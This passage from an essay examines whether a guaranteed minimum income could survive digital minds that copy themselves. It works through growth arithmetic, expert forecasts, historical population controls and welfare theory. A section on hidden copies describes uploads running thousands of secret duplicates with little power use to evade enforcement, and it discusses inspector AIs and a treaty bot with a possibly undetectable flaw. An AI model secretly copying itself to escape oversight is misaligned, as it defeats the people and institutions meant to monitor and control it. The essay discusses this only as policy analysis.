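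A society that granted a guaranteed minimum to one digital mind would find it harder to deny the same to its copies. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. On that view, a copy has the same moral status as the original. They add that beings of equal status may still deserve different treatment, and that the ease of copying could justify different rules on reproduction.

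Copying also creates a problem for Hardin's remedy of coercion by majority agreement. If every copy has a vote, opponents of a limit on copying can create a majority against it by making more copies. Shulman and Bostrom note that digital minds could become an enormous supermajority and control transfer payments and the system of property rights.

### How long the fund would last

Suppose there are *n* claimants now, the fund has room for *K*, and the number of claimants doubles every *d*. The fund is full after

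*d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*K*/*n*).

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to get from *n* to *K*. If there are 1 million claimants and room for 10 billion, it is 13.3. Reaching the limit would take about 465 years if the number of claimants doubled every 35 years, which is fast for humans, and 13.3 months if it doubled every month.

The monthly figure applies only if hardware is already available for every copy. Software can be copied in seconds, but chips, data centres and power stations take longer to build. Shiller cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch that Nvidia's capacity to supply leading chips has doubled every ten months. If each mind needs a fixed amount of hardware and the number of minds grows at that rate, the fund reaches its limit after 11 years.

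The fund may grow too. If it doubles every *D*, it lasts for

log<sub>2</sub>(*K*/*n*) / (1/*d* − 1/*D*),

provided that claimants double faster than the fund. If they do not, it never runs out. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years, and the table includes a fund that keeps pace with it.

| | Claimants double every 35 years | Claimants double every 10 months | Claimants double every month |
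|---|---|---|---|
| Fund stays the same | 465 years | 11 years | 13.3 months |
| Fund doubles every 23 years | Never full | 11.5 years | 13.3 months |
| Fund doubles every year | Never full | 66 years | 14.5 months |

Ordinary economic growth is enough to sustain a guaranteed minimum for humans for as long as the growth continues. But if the number of copied minds doubles every month, a fund that doubles every year lasts only about five weeks longer than one that does not grow. If their number grows only at the pace of chip production, the same growth in the fund adds more than fifty years. The case for early rules on copying therefore depends heavily on how quickly people can build hardware.

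Hardware might limit the number of minds less at first. Some of the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed expected that, by the time anyone can create one digital mind, there will already be enough computers to run many. A company could switch machines from training the first mind to running its copies, as AI companies now release a new chatbot to millions of people at once. The number of minds might then jump to as many as the existing machines could run, and grow more slowly afterwards.

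Better software would also let each chip run more minds. Caviola and Saad cite Epoch's estimates that the computing power used to train AI systems grows 4.6-fold each year and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At those combined rates, the effective supply of computing power would double about every three months, and the fund would last three and a half years. Growth that fast probably wouldn't last, because part of the increase in computing power used for training comes from companies spending more on it each year.

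In Shiller's moderate scenario, the world's stock of AI computing power grows twelvefold between 2030 and 2035, but only by 40 per cent between 2040 and 2050. Even so, all the computing power of 2050 could run about 33 billion minds the size of a human brain, more than three times the largest human population the UN expects. A shortage of chips could therefore give a government years to prepare, but it would not keep digital minds from outnumbering humans.

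Growth in the fund is also connected to growth in the number of minds, because the economy produces the hardware that minds run on. If creators spend a fixed share of output on hardware for minds, and each mind needs a fixed amount, then in the long run the number of minds can't grow faster than output. A state that taxes a fixed share of output can then keep paying each mind the same sum. The guarantee is at risk if creators spend a rising share of output on new minds, or if each mind needs less and less hardware.

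Cheaper minds threaten a welfare budget less if the state pays by need. If the hardware that runs one mind today can run two next year, there may be twice as many claimants, but each will cost half as much to support. Under an equal stipend set high enough for humans, twice as many claimants would double the bill. A state could also run minds more slowly. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's argument that the cost of running a mind rises roughly in proportion to its speed. Halving the speed would then let the state run twice as many minds for the same money, which is enough for one more doubling of the population, or one month's growth if it doubles monthly.

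### Resources in space

Bostrom and Shulman point out that most future resources, even within the solar system, lie beyond Earth. A civilisation that could reach them might support a far larger population. A billion times as many resources would be enough for the population to double thirty more times. That would take about a thousand years at human rates, but two and a half years at one doubling a month.

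Expansion into space cannot keep up forever with a population that keeps doubling, because nothing travels faster than light. After *t* years, settlers can have spread at most *t* light years in any direction, so the volume they can reach grows with the cube of *t*. The resources in that volume grow at the same rate if matter is spread evenly. Between years 1,000 and 1,100 of expansion, the reachable volume would grow by a third, while a population that doubled every 35 years would grow sevenfold.

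After *t* years, the sphere is growing at a rate of 3/*t* a year, which falls over time, while a population that doubles every *d* years grows at a constant rate of 0.69/*d*. The population is therefore growing faster in percentage terms once *t* is more than about 4.3 times *d*. This happens after about 150 years if the doubling time is 35 years. If the doubling time is one month, it happens after a little over four months, long before even light could reach the nearest star, which takes more than four years.

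The fund must also be able to collect revenue from distant resources. Whoever reaches an asteroid first may refuse to pay tax on it, particularly if they are more powerful than the government taxing them. Bostrom and Shulman expect a society with access to space could soon dwarf those without it, and they do not think existing territorial and property arrangements offer a stable way to divide the resources it finds.

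### Unwilling copiers and exact duplicates

Digital minds might not want copies of themselves. Evolution favoured humans who had children, but an engineer can build a mind without a desire to reproduce. Shiller expects companies to build few "free agents", meaning AI systems that pursue their own goals without much oversight, because such systems would be risky and have no obvious use.

Widespread reluctance to make copies would delay the problem only briefly. If only one digital mind in a million copies itself, and all its copies do the same, its descendants need twenty doublings to reach a million. At one doubling a month, they fill a fund with room for 10 billion in 33 months, compared with 13.3 months if all million had copied themselves from the start. To prevent this, every mind would have to be unwilling and stay unwilling. Even that would not help if a firm had the legal right to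 copy them without asking.

Another solution is to treat exact duplicates as one claimant with one guaranteed minimum. A mind that copied itself would then reduce only its own and its copies' shares, much as a large family in Törbel had to divide the same hay among more people.

It is hard to say which minds are duplicates. Copies soon diverge, and a creator could also make small changes to each one to get another stipend. Researchers have no agreed rule for such cases. Caviola and Saad looked for a way to tell one digital mind from another and found none that suited their survey. Shiller counts relationships, so a single program that acts as a friend to a hundred people counts as a hundred digital minds.

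A rule that made copies share one guaranteed minimum would not make each copy cheaper to run. A thousand copies sharing one minimum could afford to keep only a few of themselves running. The rule would protect the fund, but the state would no longer guarantee a minimum to everyone with an interest in receiving one.

### Forecasts

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people, including researchers on digital minds, specialists in AI and its regulation, philosophers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, with at least roughly as much capacity for welfare as a typical human. The median estimate of the chance that someone would create one was 20 per cent by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 73 per cent eventually.

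The survey then asked participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. They estimated how long after its creation all digital minds together would match the welfare capacity of a given number of humans. Welfare capacity means how much a being can be benefited or harmed in a way that matters morally.

| Welfare capacity equal to that of | Median estimate | Average estimate, leaving out "never" |
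|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 year | 13 years |
| 1 million humans | 2 years | 33 years |
| 1 billion humans | 5 years | 89 years |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 years | 498 years |

Each row is a thousandfold increase on the one before, or about ten doublings. If one treats the medians as a single path, capacity doubles about every five weeks in the second year, every three or four months over the next three years, and every six months after that. The averages are much longer because a few participants expected growth to take centuries.

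These numbers measure welfare capacity, not how many stipends a state would owe. One mind with a thousand times the capacity of a human would count as a thousand humans in the table, but might claim only one stipend. Assuming a digital mind exists by 2040 also makes fast growth more likely, because if one can be built that soon, digital minds are probably fairly easy to build. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already thought digital minds likely or important.

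Participants also expected public support for full civil rights to remain limited in the first ten years. On the median estimates, digital minds could therefore have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans before many countries were willing to treat them as members.

Shiller tried to count individual digital minds. To avoid deciding which systems are conscious, he looked for observable traits: lasting goals, a stable personality, general intelligence, and the ability to learn and to act in an environment. A system needs several of these traits, but not all, to count as a digital mind. A system might have these traits without having any experiences, so his totals could include many systems with no moral claim to support.

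He used two methods. In one, he listed possible uses, such as virtual friends, robot assistants and simulated characters, and estimated how many people or firms would adopt each. In the other, he projected the world's supply of AI chips and asked how many minds a small fraction of it could run.

| Year | From expected uses, median | From expected uses, high estimate | From computing power, moderate scenario |
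|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 20 billion | 532 million |
| 2040 | 561 million | 42.5 billion | 1.7 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 91 billion | 2.3 billion |

The last column assumes that 0.01 per cent of AI computing power goes to digital minds and that each mind needs no more of it than a small language model does. If each needed as much as a human brain, the figure for 2050 would be about 3 million. The two methods therefore agree less closely than they appear to in the table, because changing the assumed computing power per mind changes one of the estimates several hundredfold.

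The median estimate of the number of digital minds based on their expected uses doubles about every ten or eleven months between 2030 and 2035, close to the recent pace of chip production. From 2035 to 2050 it doubles about every six years. Shiller thinks demand will limit the number of digital minds more than computing power will, because people build them to meet human needs and one person can use only so many virtual friends. If he is right, digital minds would multiply more slowly after 2035 than an economy that doubled every year, but still faster than one that grew by 3 per cent a year.

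A guaranteed minimum could remove that limit on demand. Shiller notes that free agents might reproduce and become very numerous if nobody regulated them, but he leaves this out of his model. He also does not consider minds that people create to collect a stipend. If the state's stipend for a copy exceeded the cost of running it, a creator who could take part of the difference would profit from minds that nobody had any use for.

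## Restricting reproduction

A state can keep paying every member a full minimum if it controls how many members there are. But restricting reproduction would infringe a freedom that most people consider basic, and a state that restricted only digital minds might also be discriminating against them. Shulman and Bostrom address both worries with a thought experiment about a machine that makes babies out of garden debris.

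### The baby reactor

The machine is a biochemical reactor that produces a baby every few minutes. At one every five minutes, a single owner could have more than 100,000 children in a year. Shulman and Bostrom think that human societies would limit how fast people could reproduce rather than let a few such owners bankrupt the welfare system. They argue that if such a limit would be acceptable for humans, a similar one may be acceptable for digital minds. The argument has three premises.

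1. It would be acceptable to limit how fast humans reproduced if they had such reactors.
2. Digital minds that can copy themselves have the same power in every respect that matters here.
3. A limit that is acceptable for one group is acceptable for any other group with the same power.

Shulman and Bostrom support the first premise by predicting what societies would do, but societies have done many things they should not have. A better reason to accept the premise is that without a limit on reproduction, the welfare system would collapse and the children already born would lose their support.

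Under the third premise, a state that limited copying by digital minds would have to apply the same limit to a human who used a reactor, or who uploaded and then copied himself. A law that nobody may create more than five new minds a year would satisfy the premise, although it would rarely affect human parents.

The second premise is the weakest. A reactor baby needs about twenty years of care, but a copied worker could start paying tax at once, so copying may not need a limit until new copies stop covering the cost of their guaranteed minimum. Copying may also be the only way a digital mind can reproduce, while a human who lost the use of a reactor could still have a child in the ordinary way. The thought experiment therefore supports limiting the rate of copying, but not banning it completely.

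Humans who voted for a limit on reactors would have to live under it themselves, but if humans alone decided the rules on copying, they would mostly be restricting others for their own benefit. That would hardly be mutual coercion in Hardin's sense. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans in this way would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. If every copy had a vote, however, whoever made the most copies would gain control, so Shulman and Bostrom suggest, as one option, that anyone who duplicates themselves should share a single vote with their duplicates.

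### What the right to reproduce protects

Under paragraph 16 of the United Nations' *Proclamation of the Teheran, 1968* (1968), parents have a basic right "to determine freely and responsibly the number and the spacing of their children". In 1994, a UN conference in Cairo restated this as a right of all couples and individuals. The Cairo text, which appears in Stakeholder Forum's *Toolkit for Women*, adds that people should be able to make these decisions free of "discrimination, coercion and violence". Another passage of the text, which UNFPA (2004) quotes, adds that they should consider the needs of their living and future children and their responsibilities towards the community.

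Both texts include the word "responsibly", so it is hard to read either as a right to have any number of children regardless of the effect on others. Neither passage includes a reason for the right, and some possible reasons may apply only to beings with bodies.

The philosopher Sarah Conly finds no justification for a right to have unlimited children. In *One child* (2016), a summary of her book of the same name, she allows that people have a right to whatever they need for a decent life. She doubts that anyone needs children for that, but even if they do, she thinks one child is enough to make a family. She also accepts that people have a right to live by their own values, but not if this does devastating harm to others. She thinks that having a second child now does such harm, given a projected population of 11.2 billion in 2100. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2015), she adds that there is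 no reason to let only some groups have children, so equality gives each of us a claim to one child, but no more.

*Sarah Conly, One Child*, a review of Conly's book, notes that her conclusion is conditional on overpopulation. The UN now projects about a billion fewer people in 2100 than she assumed and expects the population to be falling by then, which makes a worldwide one-child limit harder to justify. *Beyond the one-child policy*, a reply to Conly, argues that other population policies would fit better with a richer understanding of people's interests.

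Conly does not think a state may use any means it likes to stop people from having another child, even where they have no right to one. Forced abortion and sterilisation violate a person's right to bodily integrity. She compares the state to a landowner who can stop a trespasser only by shooting him. The trespasser has no right to be there, but the owner still may not shoot. She would allow taxes and fines.

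Bodily integrity rules out many ways of preventing a birth, because pregnancy takes place inside someone's body. A state could stop a digital mind from copying itself by refusing it more hardware, which would leave the mind unchanged. Rewriting the mind so that it no longer wanted copies would be much closer to forced sterilisation.

The state has a reason to stay out of people's sexual relationships because they are intimate, but copying need not involve a relationship. The interest in family life probably applies to some digital minds, such as one that wants to raise a new and different mind, but it would not justify making a thousand adult duplicates. Equality applies to digital minds, since a state that lets some of them reproduce needs a reason to refuse others. A firm that copies its workers can claim none of these protections for itself, because it has neither a body nor a family.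 Its freedom to copy is a commercial freedom, which states often restrict.

### Bans, quotas, permits and bonds

A ban on creating new minds takes the freedom to reproduce from rich and poor alike, although anyone who made copies before the ban keeps that advantage. It also prevents copies that would pay more in tax than they drew in welfare, so it can leave the fund with less money for the poor.

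A quota allows each member a certain number of new minds and forbids them to sell the allowance. Everyone keeps some freedom to reproduce and the rich cannot buy a larger allowance, though the poor may be unable to afford the minds they are allowed. If every human couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, but a population of digital minds limited to one copy each can grow forever, because a copy needs only one parent, the parent keeps running, and the copy has its own allowance. If each mind made its copy ten days after it started, 1,000 minds would become 37,000 in a year. To keep the number steady, a state could allow a new copy only when an existing mind shut down.

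The economist Kenneth Boulding proposed tradable permits in 1964. Each young woman would receive permits for about 2.2 children, enough to keep the population steady, and could buy or sell them in tenths of a child. The total would be fixed, but individuals could have more children by buying permits. A poor woman could sell her permits if she did not want children, but she might also sell them when she did, because she needed the money. Boulding thought permits would reduce inequality, because the rich would spend their wealth on large families. Permits for copying minds are less likely to do so, since a copy can earn money for its creator. If a copy brings in a profit of 3 units a year, a permit to make it is worth 60 units at 5 per cent interest, and a mind living near subsistence could rarely outbid a firm for one.

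A bond is money that a creator must set aside for a new mind's needs before creating the mind. It limits numbers only indirectly, since anyone who can pay may create as many minds as they like. It protects the fund but makes the freedom to reproduce depend on wealth. If the floor for a digital mind costs 1,000 units a year, a bond earning 5 per cent interest must be 20,000 units to cover it indefinitely. A poor mind could not raise that much without a loan, even if its copy would easily earn its own living.

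### China's limits on births

China began enforcing limits on births about a decade before its one-child policy. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Feng and Cai, 2015) describes the "later, longer, fewer" campaign of the 1970s, which required couples to marry late, wait several years between births, and stop at two children in cities or three in the countryside. Local officials kept records of women's contraceptive use and menstrual cycles. If a woman became pregnant without permission, they pressed her to have an abortion and threatened to deny the baby household registration, without which it could not receive ration coupons or go to school. Fertility fell from nearly six children per woman around 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade.

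The government nevertheless introduced a one-child limit in 1980. Guo, Yi and Zhang (2026), in *From Birth Control to Pronatalism*, attribute the decision partly to missile scientists, whose computer projections of China's population alarmed its leaders and overrode the more cautious views of social scientists. According to Whyte and colleagues, doctors performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations in 1983. In 1984, after resistance in the countryside, the government began to let some rural couples have a second child, commonly if the first was a girl.

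Chinese officials say the one-child policy prevented 400 million births. Whyte and colleagues trace this figure to a government study from the late 1990s, which assumed that without limits the birth rate would have continued the slow, steady decline of 1950 to 1970. By 1998, there had been 338 million fewer births than this assumption implied. Officials later raised the number to 400 million and counted from 1980 instead of 1970, although most of the fall in fertility had come before 1980.

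Whyte and colleagues compared China with 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 but no compulsory limits. In 1998, those countries averaged 22.0 births per thousand people, and China had 15.6. The government study assumed that China would have had 28.4 without the limits. China's rate was therefore 6.4 below the average of the comparison countries, about half the reduction of 12.8 that officials claimed for that year. Whyte and colleagues attribute most of the fall in fertility after 1980 to economic growth.

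The demographer Daniel Goodkind used the same 16 countries to defend the official number. He estimated that China would have had about 520 million more people by 2015 if its fertility had followed theirs, and attributed about 400 million of these to the one-child policy. But China's economy grew much faster than theirs, so its birth rate would probably have fallen faster too, even without the policy.

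Zhang (2017), in *The Evolution of China's One-Child Policy and Its Effects on Family Outcomes*, explains why the policy's effect is hard to measure. Fertility had already fallen sharply under the earlier campaign, and the one-child policy began at almost the same time as the market reforms that started decades of rapid growth. Researchers also disagree about how much the earlier campaign reduced fertility. Guo and colleagues cite one estimate that it caused about half of the fall in the 1970s and another that it caused about 30 per cent.

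The limit also gave parents who wanted a son a reason to avoid having a daughter. According to *Land Reform and Sex Selection in China* (2018), the number of boys born for each girl rose from 1.06 in 1978 to 1.20 in 2000. Some of this imbalance might have appeared without the limit. The paper looks at land reform as another possible cause, and Conly points out that India also has an unnatural ratio, though it doesn't limit births.

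By July 2021, China had abolished all limits on family size and the penalties for exceeding them, according to *Family planning and its economic outcomes*. Births still fell, from at least 16 million a year between 2011 and 2017 to below 10 million in 2022. Guo and colleagues conclude that low fertility in China now has less to do with quotas than with the cost of raising children and a weak desire to have them.

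### India's sterilisation campaign

In June 1975, the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency and suspended many civil liberties. Her government set targets for sterilisation, and local officials who had to meet them often withheld pay, licences or other benefits from people who refused. In some places the police took men to be sterilised by force. The poor were the least able to refuse. Doctors sterilised more than eight million people in the year to March 1977, most of them men. Gandhi lost the election that month, partly because of anger at the campaign.

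### Which harms could recur with software

The worst harms in both countries came from operations that people had not freely agreed to. A limit on copying would not require such operations, so these campaigns are not evidence that such a limit would be cruel.

Some other failures of past population control programmes could recur with digital minds. In China from 1991, local officials who missed birth targets could lose promotions or their jobs. If officials had targets for the number of digital minds, some might delete minds to meet them, and deletions could be easier to hide than sterilisations. China's leaders also relied on population projections that proved inaccurate, and forecasts of the number of digital minds are even less certain.

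A limit on copying that turned out to be too strict would be easier to correct than an overly strict limit on human births. A country that has had too few births for thirty years cannot produce the missing thirty-year-olds, but a state that lifted its limit on copying could have millions more adult minds as soon as it had the hardware. If the limit were too loose, the state would have extra minds to support and could not reduce their number without killing some. A state that is unsure where to set the limit therefore has a reason to start strict and relax it later, and this reason does not apply to human births.

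### Finding hidden copies

In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, Hanson and Hughes (2007) discuss whether a government could enforce rules on uploads. Hanson imagines an upload who needs 10,000 workers. Each worker costs $1 a year to run, but the legal wage is $100. Lawful workers would cost him $1 million a year, while 10,000 secret copies of himself would cost $10,000 a year, plus the expense of hiding the computers. The copies would be unlikely to report him. Hanson thinks a government trying to catch him might have to inspect every computer that could run uploads efficiently.

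How hard the copies would be to find depends partly on how much electricity they use. If each needed 200 watts, as a mind the size of a human brain might today, 10,000 of them would use two megawatts, and an electricity company would notice. If each needed 700 times less, all 10,000 together would use about as much as an electric kettle.

Secret copies cost the fund nothing directly, because they cannot claim the guaranteed minimum without revealing themselves. But they compete with the lawful workers whose taxes pay for it, and they all become claimants once someone finds them.

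James Hughes, a bioethicist, replies that people also evade taxes and minimum-wage laws, and that the solution is to enforce the law better, not to give it up. Conly similarly argues that fines for extra births need to deter only most people. This argument is more convincing for births than for copies, because a family that ignores the limit may add one or two children, while John Smith alone adds 10,000 workers.

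Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to monitor privately owned computers, partly because someone could secretly imprison or mistreat minds inside them. To protect privacy, they suggest a digital inspector that examines everything on a computer, reports only whether a crime is happening, and then discards its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be public, so anyone could check how it works. The owner would still need assurance that the inspector was running the published code, and that the government would not later use it to look for other things. The intrusion would be worse for a digital mind than for a human owner, because the computer contains the mind's thoughts and memories.

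### Countries that opt out

Firms could avoid a strict limit by moving to a country without one. Hanson and Hughes agree that only global governance could prevent this. A country acting alone could still protect its fund by refusing support to minds created elsewhere, much as Törbel refused grazing to foreigners. It would be harder to protect its workers from competition with those minds, or to protect itself from a neighbour whose output doubled every few months.

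Bostrom and Shulman suggest that rival states could jointly build an AI, which they call a "treaty bot", to enforce a treaty between them. They acknowledge that this would fail if one state could build in a flaw that the other couldn't detect.

### Minds created unlawfully

Some people will create minds unlawfully under any rules, and those minds will need support. A baby from an unlicensed reactor has done nothing wrong. Chinese officials who threatened to deny registration to unauthorised babies were threatening to harm the child to deter the parents. A state that deleted unlawful copies, or cut off their computing power, would likewise be harming the copies to deter their creators, and the harm would be worse.

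If the state supports these minds, however, it may give their creator what he wanted. Someone who wanted 10,000 copies of himself would have them, and the public would pay to run them. The state could charge him for their support, but at 1,000 units each, he would owe 10 million units a year, and he may have spent all his money on hardware. Penalties would therefore have to deter most people in advance, and the fund would need a reserve for the minds that others created anyway.

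Bostrom and Shulman suggest that copies made through illegal mass replication might have less political power than similar minds, so that nobody would make them to gain influence. This would still disadvantage the copies for what their creator did, but it is easier to defend than denying them support, because a mind needs computing power to live and doesn't need a vote.

A copy's innocence is less clear if the creator copied himself. John Smith's copies remember planning the crime and still share his intentions. Bostrom and Shulman point out that we hold people responsible for what they did earlier in life, and suggest that closely related digital minds might share responsibility in a similar way. Each copy might then owe part of the fine. Even then, the state would not be entitled to let the copies die, just as it is not entitled to let human prisoners starve.

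### Minds that never exist

Hanson also objects to the effect a successful limit would have. He argues that the only way to keep wages for uploads far above the cost of creating them is to prevent the vast majority of uploads from existing. Suppose employers spend $1 trillion a year on uploads, whatever the wage. At a yearly wage of $1, they employ a trillion uploads, but at $100 they employ only 10 billion, so the higher wage prevents 99 in 100 from existing. Hanson thinks this would require far harsher population controls than China's. He also thinks it is good to create beings whose lives are worth living, which counts against preventing so many of them.

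Hughes asks why taxes, minimum wages and safety laws could not raise uploads' wages, as they can for humans. Hanson answers that if these measures raised wages a lot, they would, like limits on copying, prevent most uploads from existing, because firms would have less reason to make them. Hughes agrees but still supports limits on copying. He argues that only existing people have rights, so a possible upload has no right to be created.

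If Hughes is right, a limit on reproduction does not wrong the minds it prevents from existing. Only someone who exists can have a complaint, such as a mind that wants to copy itself but is not allowed to, and that complaint is only as strong as the mind's right to reproduce.

Shulman and Bostrom warn against the stricter view that we have duties only to people who already exist. It would imply that we have no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. Hughes does not hold this view. He wants whoever lives in the future to be as happy as possible, but denies that we are obliged to bring them into existence. Hanson could accept that preventing so many good lives wrongs nobody and still think it makes the world worse, though he allows that this need not decide the matter.

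## Withdrawing or limiting the guarantee

A society could also leave everyone free to reproduce and stop paying for other people's children. An economics teacher writing on the economics website Econlib (2006) asked why Hardin, who had identified the welfare state as the source of the problem, wanted to control births instead of reforming welfare. A reader answered that welfare reform would solve Hardin's problem only if it meant letting children die.

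### Malthus's plan

Malthus first published his plan to end parish relief in the 1803 edition of *An Essay on the Principle of Population* and kept it in later editions. He accepted that some children would suffer. Children of marriages that took place more than a year after the law passed would never be entitled to relief, nor would illegitimate children born more than two years after it passed. People already on relief would keep it. Clergymen would warn couples about to marry that they had to support their own children. A man who could not afford a family would still have "the most perfect liberty" to marry, but his family would have to live on his wages and private charity.

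Malthus rejected the milder option of capping what parishes spent on relief. If the parish stopped paying once the money ran out, the last people to need help would get nothing, while others in no greater need received support. If it divided the money among everyone in need, it would promise to support the poor and then give them too little to live on.

Malthus claimed that nobody could justly complain about his plan, because everyone would have fair warning. But only the parents would be warned, and their child would go hungry. He replied that children always gain or lose by their parents' conduct, and that fear for their children restrains even irresponsible parents. The plan therefore depends on the threat to the children. He would punish parents who deserted an infant but would not have the parish feed it, because the infant was "comparatively speaking, of little value to the society".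 In a passage from the 1803 edition, quoted in the World Socialist Movement's *Notes on Economic History (12)*, he denied that a man has any right to food if his parents cannot feed him and nobody wants his labour.

The economists David Ricardo and Harriet Martineau also called for abolishing poor relief, according to the History of Economic Thought Website's *Malthusian Social Policy*. Parliament instead kept relief in the Act of 1834 but sought to restrict it to workhouses for the able-bodied.

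Malthus's deterrent, the fear of seeing one's children go hungry, would be weaker for digital minds. That fear gives a father a reason to delay marriage, but a firm may feel nothing when it switches off a copy that is no longer profitable. Ending public support would still make the firm pay to run its copies, but would not make it care what happened to them afterwards.

### Hardin's lifeboat

By 1974 Hardin was arguing against aid to poor countries, in *Lifeboat Ethics* (Hardin, 1974), a *Psychology Today* article, and at greater length in *Living on a lifeboat* (Hardin, 1974). He compares a rich nation to a lifeboat with 50 people aboard and room for 60, surrounded by 100 swimmers who want to get in. If the passengers take everyone, the boat sinks. If they take ten, they lose their safety margin and have to choose which ten. Hardin would admit nobody. He says passengers who feel guilty may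 give up their seats, but this would only replace people who have a conscience with people who don't.

Hardin's lifeboat would fill up even if nobody else boarded, because its passengers have children. He estimated that the American population was doubling every 87 years, a rate at which 50 passengers become 60 in about 23 years. Digital passengers who doubled every month would reach 60 in about eight days. A nation that turns away foreigners therefore still faces the problem Hardin described in 1968, which concerned people born inside the system.

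Hardin also opposed a world food bank. He argued that without aid, a country that outgrows its harvests loses people to famine until the rest can feed themselves. Food from abroad prevents this fall in population, so growth continues from a higher level and the next famine is larger. Hardin answered the objection that the hungry are not to blame by calling blame and punishment "irrelevant" and saying that only the consequences of the food bank matter. Mandle (2004), in a blog post that shares the title of Hardin's essay, *Lifeboat Ethics*, points out that Hardin immediately goes on to criticise "slovenly rulers" who would not bother to save grain. Hardin's point about incentives can be made without blaming anyone, but it assumes that rulers care whether their subjects starve.

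The ecologists William Murdoch and Allan Oaten replied to Hardin in 1975, in "Population and Food: Metaphors and the Reality". They denied that more food simply produces more people. They argued that when poor families have better health care, schooling and incomes, more of their children survive and parents choose to have fewer, so the right kind of aid could slow population growth. Birth rates have since fallen, which fits their argument. Hardin had projected that seven poor countries, including Colombia and Thailand, would together grow from 210 million people to 3.54 billion in 87 years. Women in Colombia and Thailand now have about one child each. The fall in birth rates undermines Hardin's projection, though it doesn't prove that aid was the cause.

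The philosopher Onora O'Neill, then publishing as Onora Nell, used the lifeboat to argue for the opposite conclusion. Nell (1975), in *Lifeboat Earth*, starts from the right not to be killed unjustifiably and derives a duty to try to prevent and postpone famine deaths. If a boat carries enough food for everyone, passengers who keep someone from eating kill that person. She does not assume a right to welfare, so her argument applies even to people who reject any guaranteed minimum. The argument is at least as strong for a digital mind, since switching off a mind while there is power to spare looks more like killing than failing to send grain does. It helps less once there is too little for everyone, but the duty begins before the shortage, so it could also support early limits on copying.

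### Four partial guarantees

A society can keep part of the guarantee by dividing a fixed fund equally among its members. Each share shrinks as members arrive, so it may become too small to keep anyone alive. Malthus's objection to capped relief applies if people have no other income. It has less force against a payment like Alaska's dividend, which residents receive on top of their wages and which was never guaranteed to cover their needs.

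A floor for humans only, or for existing members only, is no longer universal. If a million humans each need 5,000 units a year, a floor for humans costs 5 billion units a year, however many digital minds there are. Malthus's plan limited relief to existing members, so its cost would have fallen as they died. The cost of supporting existing digital members might never fall, because they might never die. It could also be hard to identify them. If an existing member copies itself the day after the list closes, both minds will remember being members, but the state will support only one.

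If creators must pay, they are no longer free to create unconditionally. A creator who had to deposit 20,000 units for each copy could afford few copies, but insurance might reduce the cost. If one copy in ten eventually cannot support itself, an insurer could charge about 2,000 units a copy. This works only if the copies fail independently. Ten thousand copies of one mind have the same skills, and a better program could put them all out of work in the same week. The insurer would then owe 200 million units, having collected only 20 million.

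Support in kind ends the recipient's free use of the guarantee. The state provides computing power instead of money and forbids the recipient to run copies on it. But the recipient can still spend the money this saves on copying. Suppose a mind earns 600 units a year and costs 1,000 a year to run. If the state covers the running cost, the mind can save its wages for five years and buy the 3,000 units' worth of hardware needed for a copy. If each copy gets the same support and does the same, the population doubles every five years, far slower than the fourfold yearly growth under the cash stipend of 10,000 units. A mind might also run at half speed and give the spare computing power to a secret copy. To prevent this, the state would have to inspect the computer that held the mind's thoughts.

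### Who should pay for a new mind

The main objection to limiting the guarantee is that a new mind did not choose to exist and should not suffer for its creator's decision. A copy whose life is barely tolerable still has a complaint, even if it would otherwise not exist at all. Parents who starve their child cannot defend themselves by saying that they gave it life, and neither can a creator who neglects a copy.

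This establishes that somebody should support the mind, but not who. In a later essay on world hunger, O'Neill came to prefer a theory of obligations to one of rights, according to a summary from Oxford University Press. That approach suits this problem, because the difficulty is deciding who has the duty.

The philosopher Eric Rakowski argued in *Equal Justice* (1991) that parents should provide for their children out of their own share of resources, because the parents chose to have them and other people did not. In the earlier example, 100 people share 1,000 units equally, and one birth reduces everyone's share from 10 to 9.9. On Rakowski's view, the other 98 people would keep their 10 units each, while the parents and child would share 20, or about 6.7 each. With three children, each of the five family members would have 4 units, the subsistence level. A fourth child would take the family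 below that level, and either other people would have to help or someone would go hungry.

Paula Casal and Andrew Williams argued in "Rights, Equality and Procreation" (1995) that justice may require a tax on parents whose children burden others, without requiring a subsidy for parents whose children benefit others. If the same principle applied to copies, a firm would pay when its copies drew more from the fund than they added, but would receive nothing extra when they added more than they drew.

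Olsaretti's account of children as socialised goods counts against this one-sided rule. A state that taxes the earnings of successful copies but charges creators for unsuccessful ones shares in the gains but not the losses. Her case for sharing costs is stronger for human parents, who do not own what their children earn, than for a firm that profits from its copies. If digital minds owned their wages, a creator would be in much the same position as a parent.

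### Excluding digital minds

Guaranteeing a minimum only to humans would be the simplest way to protect the fund, but the state would need a reason to exclude digital minds. Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed two principles that rule out some possible reasons, and Shulman and Bostrom adopt them as a test.

- **Substrate non-discrimination:** two minds that work alike and have the same experiences have equal moral status, whatever each is made of.
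- **Ontogeny non-discrimination:** two such minds also have equal moral status however each of them came to exist.

Suppose a woman receiving the guaranteed minimum becomes an emulation that functions and feels exactly as she did. Under the substrate principle, the state cannot stop her payments on the ground that she now matters less. Under the ontogeny principle, it cannot treat a later copy of her as less important because the copy was made on a computer rather than born. Neither principle covers a mind that works very differently from a human one, so many AI systems might fall outside both. Such a mind could have a weaker or stronger claim than a human.

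Bostrom and Shulman mention two theories that might allow exceptions. Mary Anne Warren held that relationships can raise a being's moral status, as they do for pets and babies. Shelly Kagan holds that a severely cognitively disabled human has a higher status than an animal with similar abilities, because the human could so easily have had typical human abilities. Both theories raise the status of beings with limited capacities, so they give little reason to lower the status of an emulation with all the capacities of an adult.

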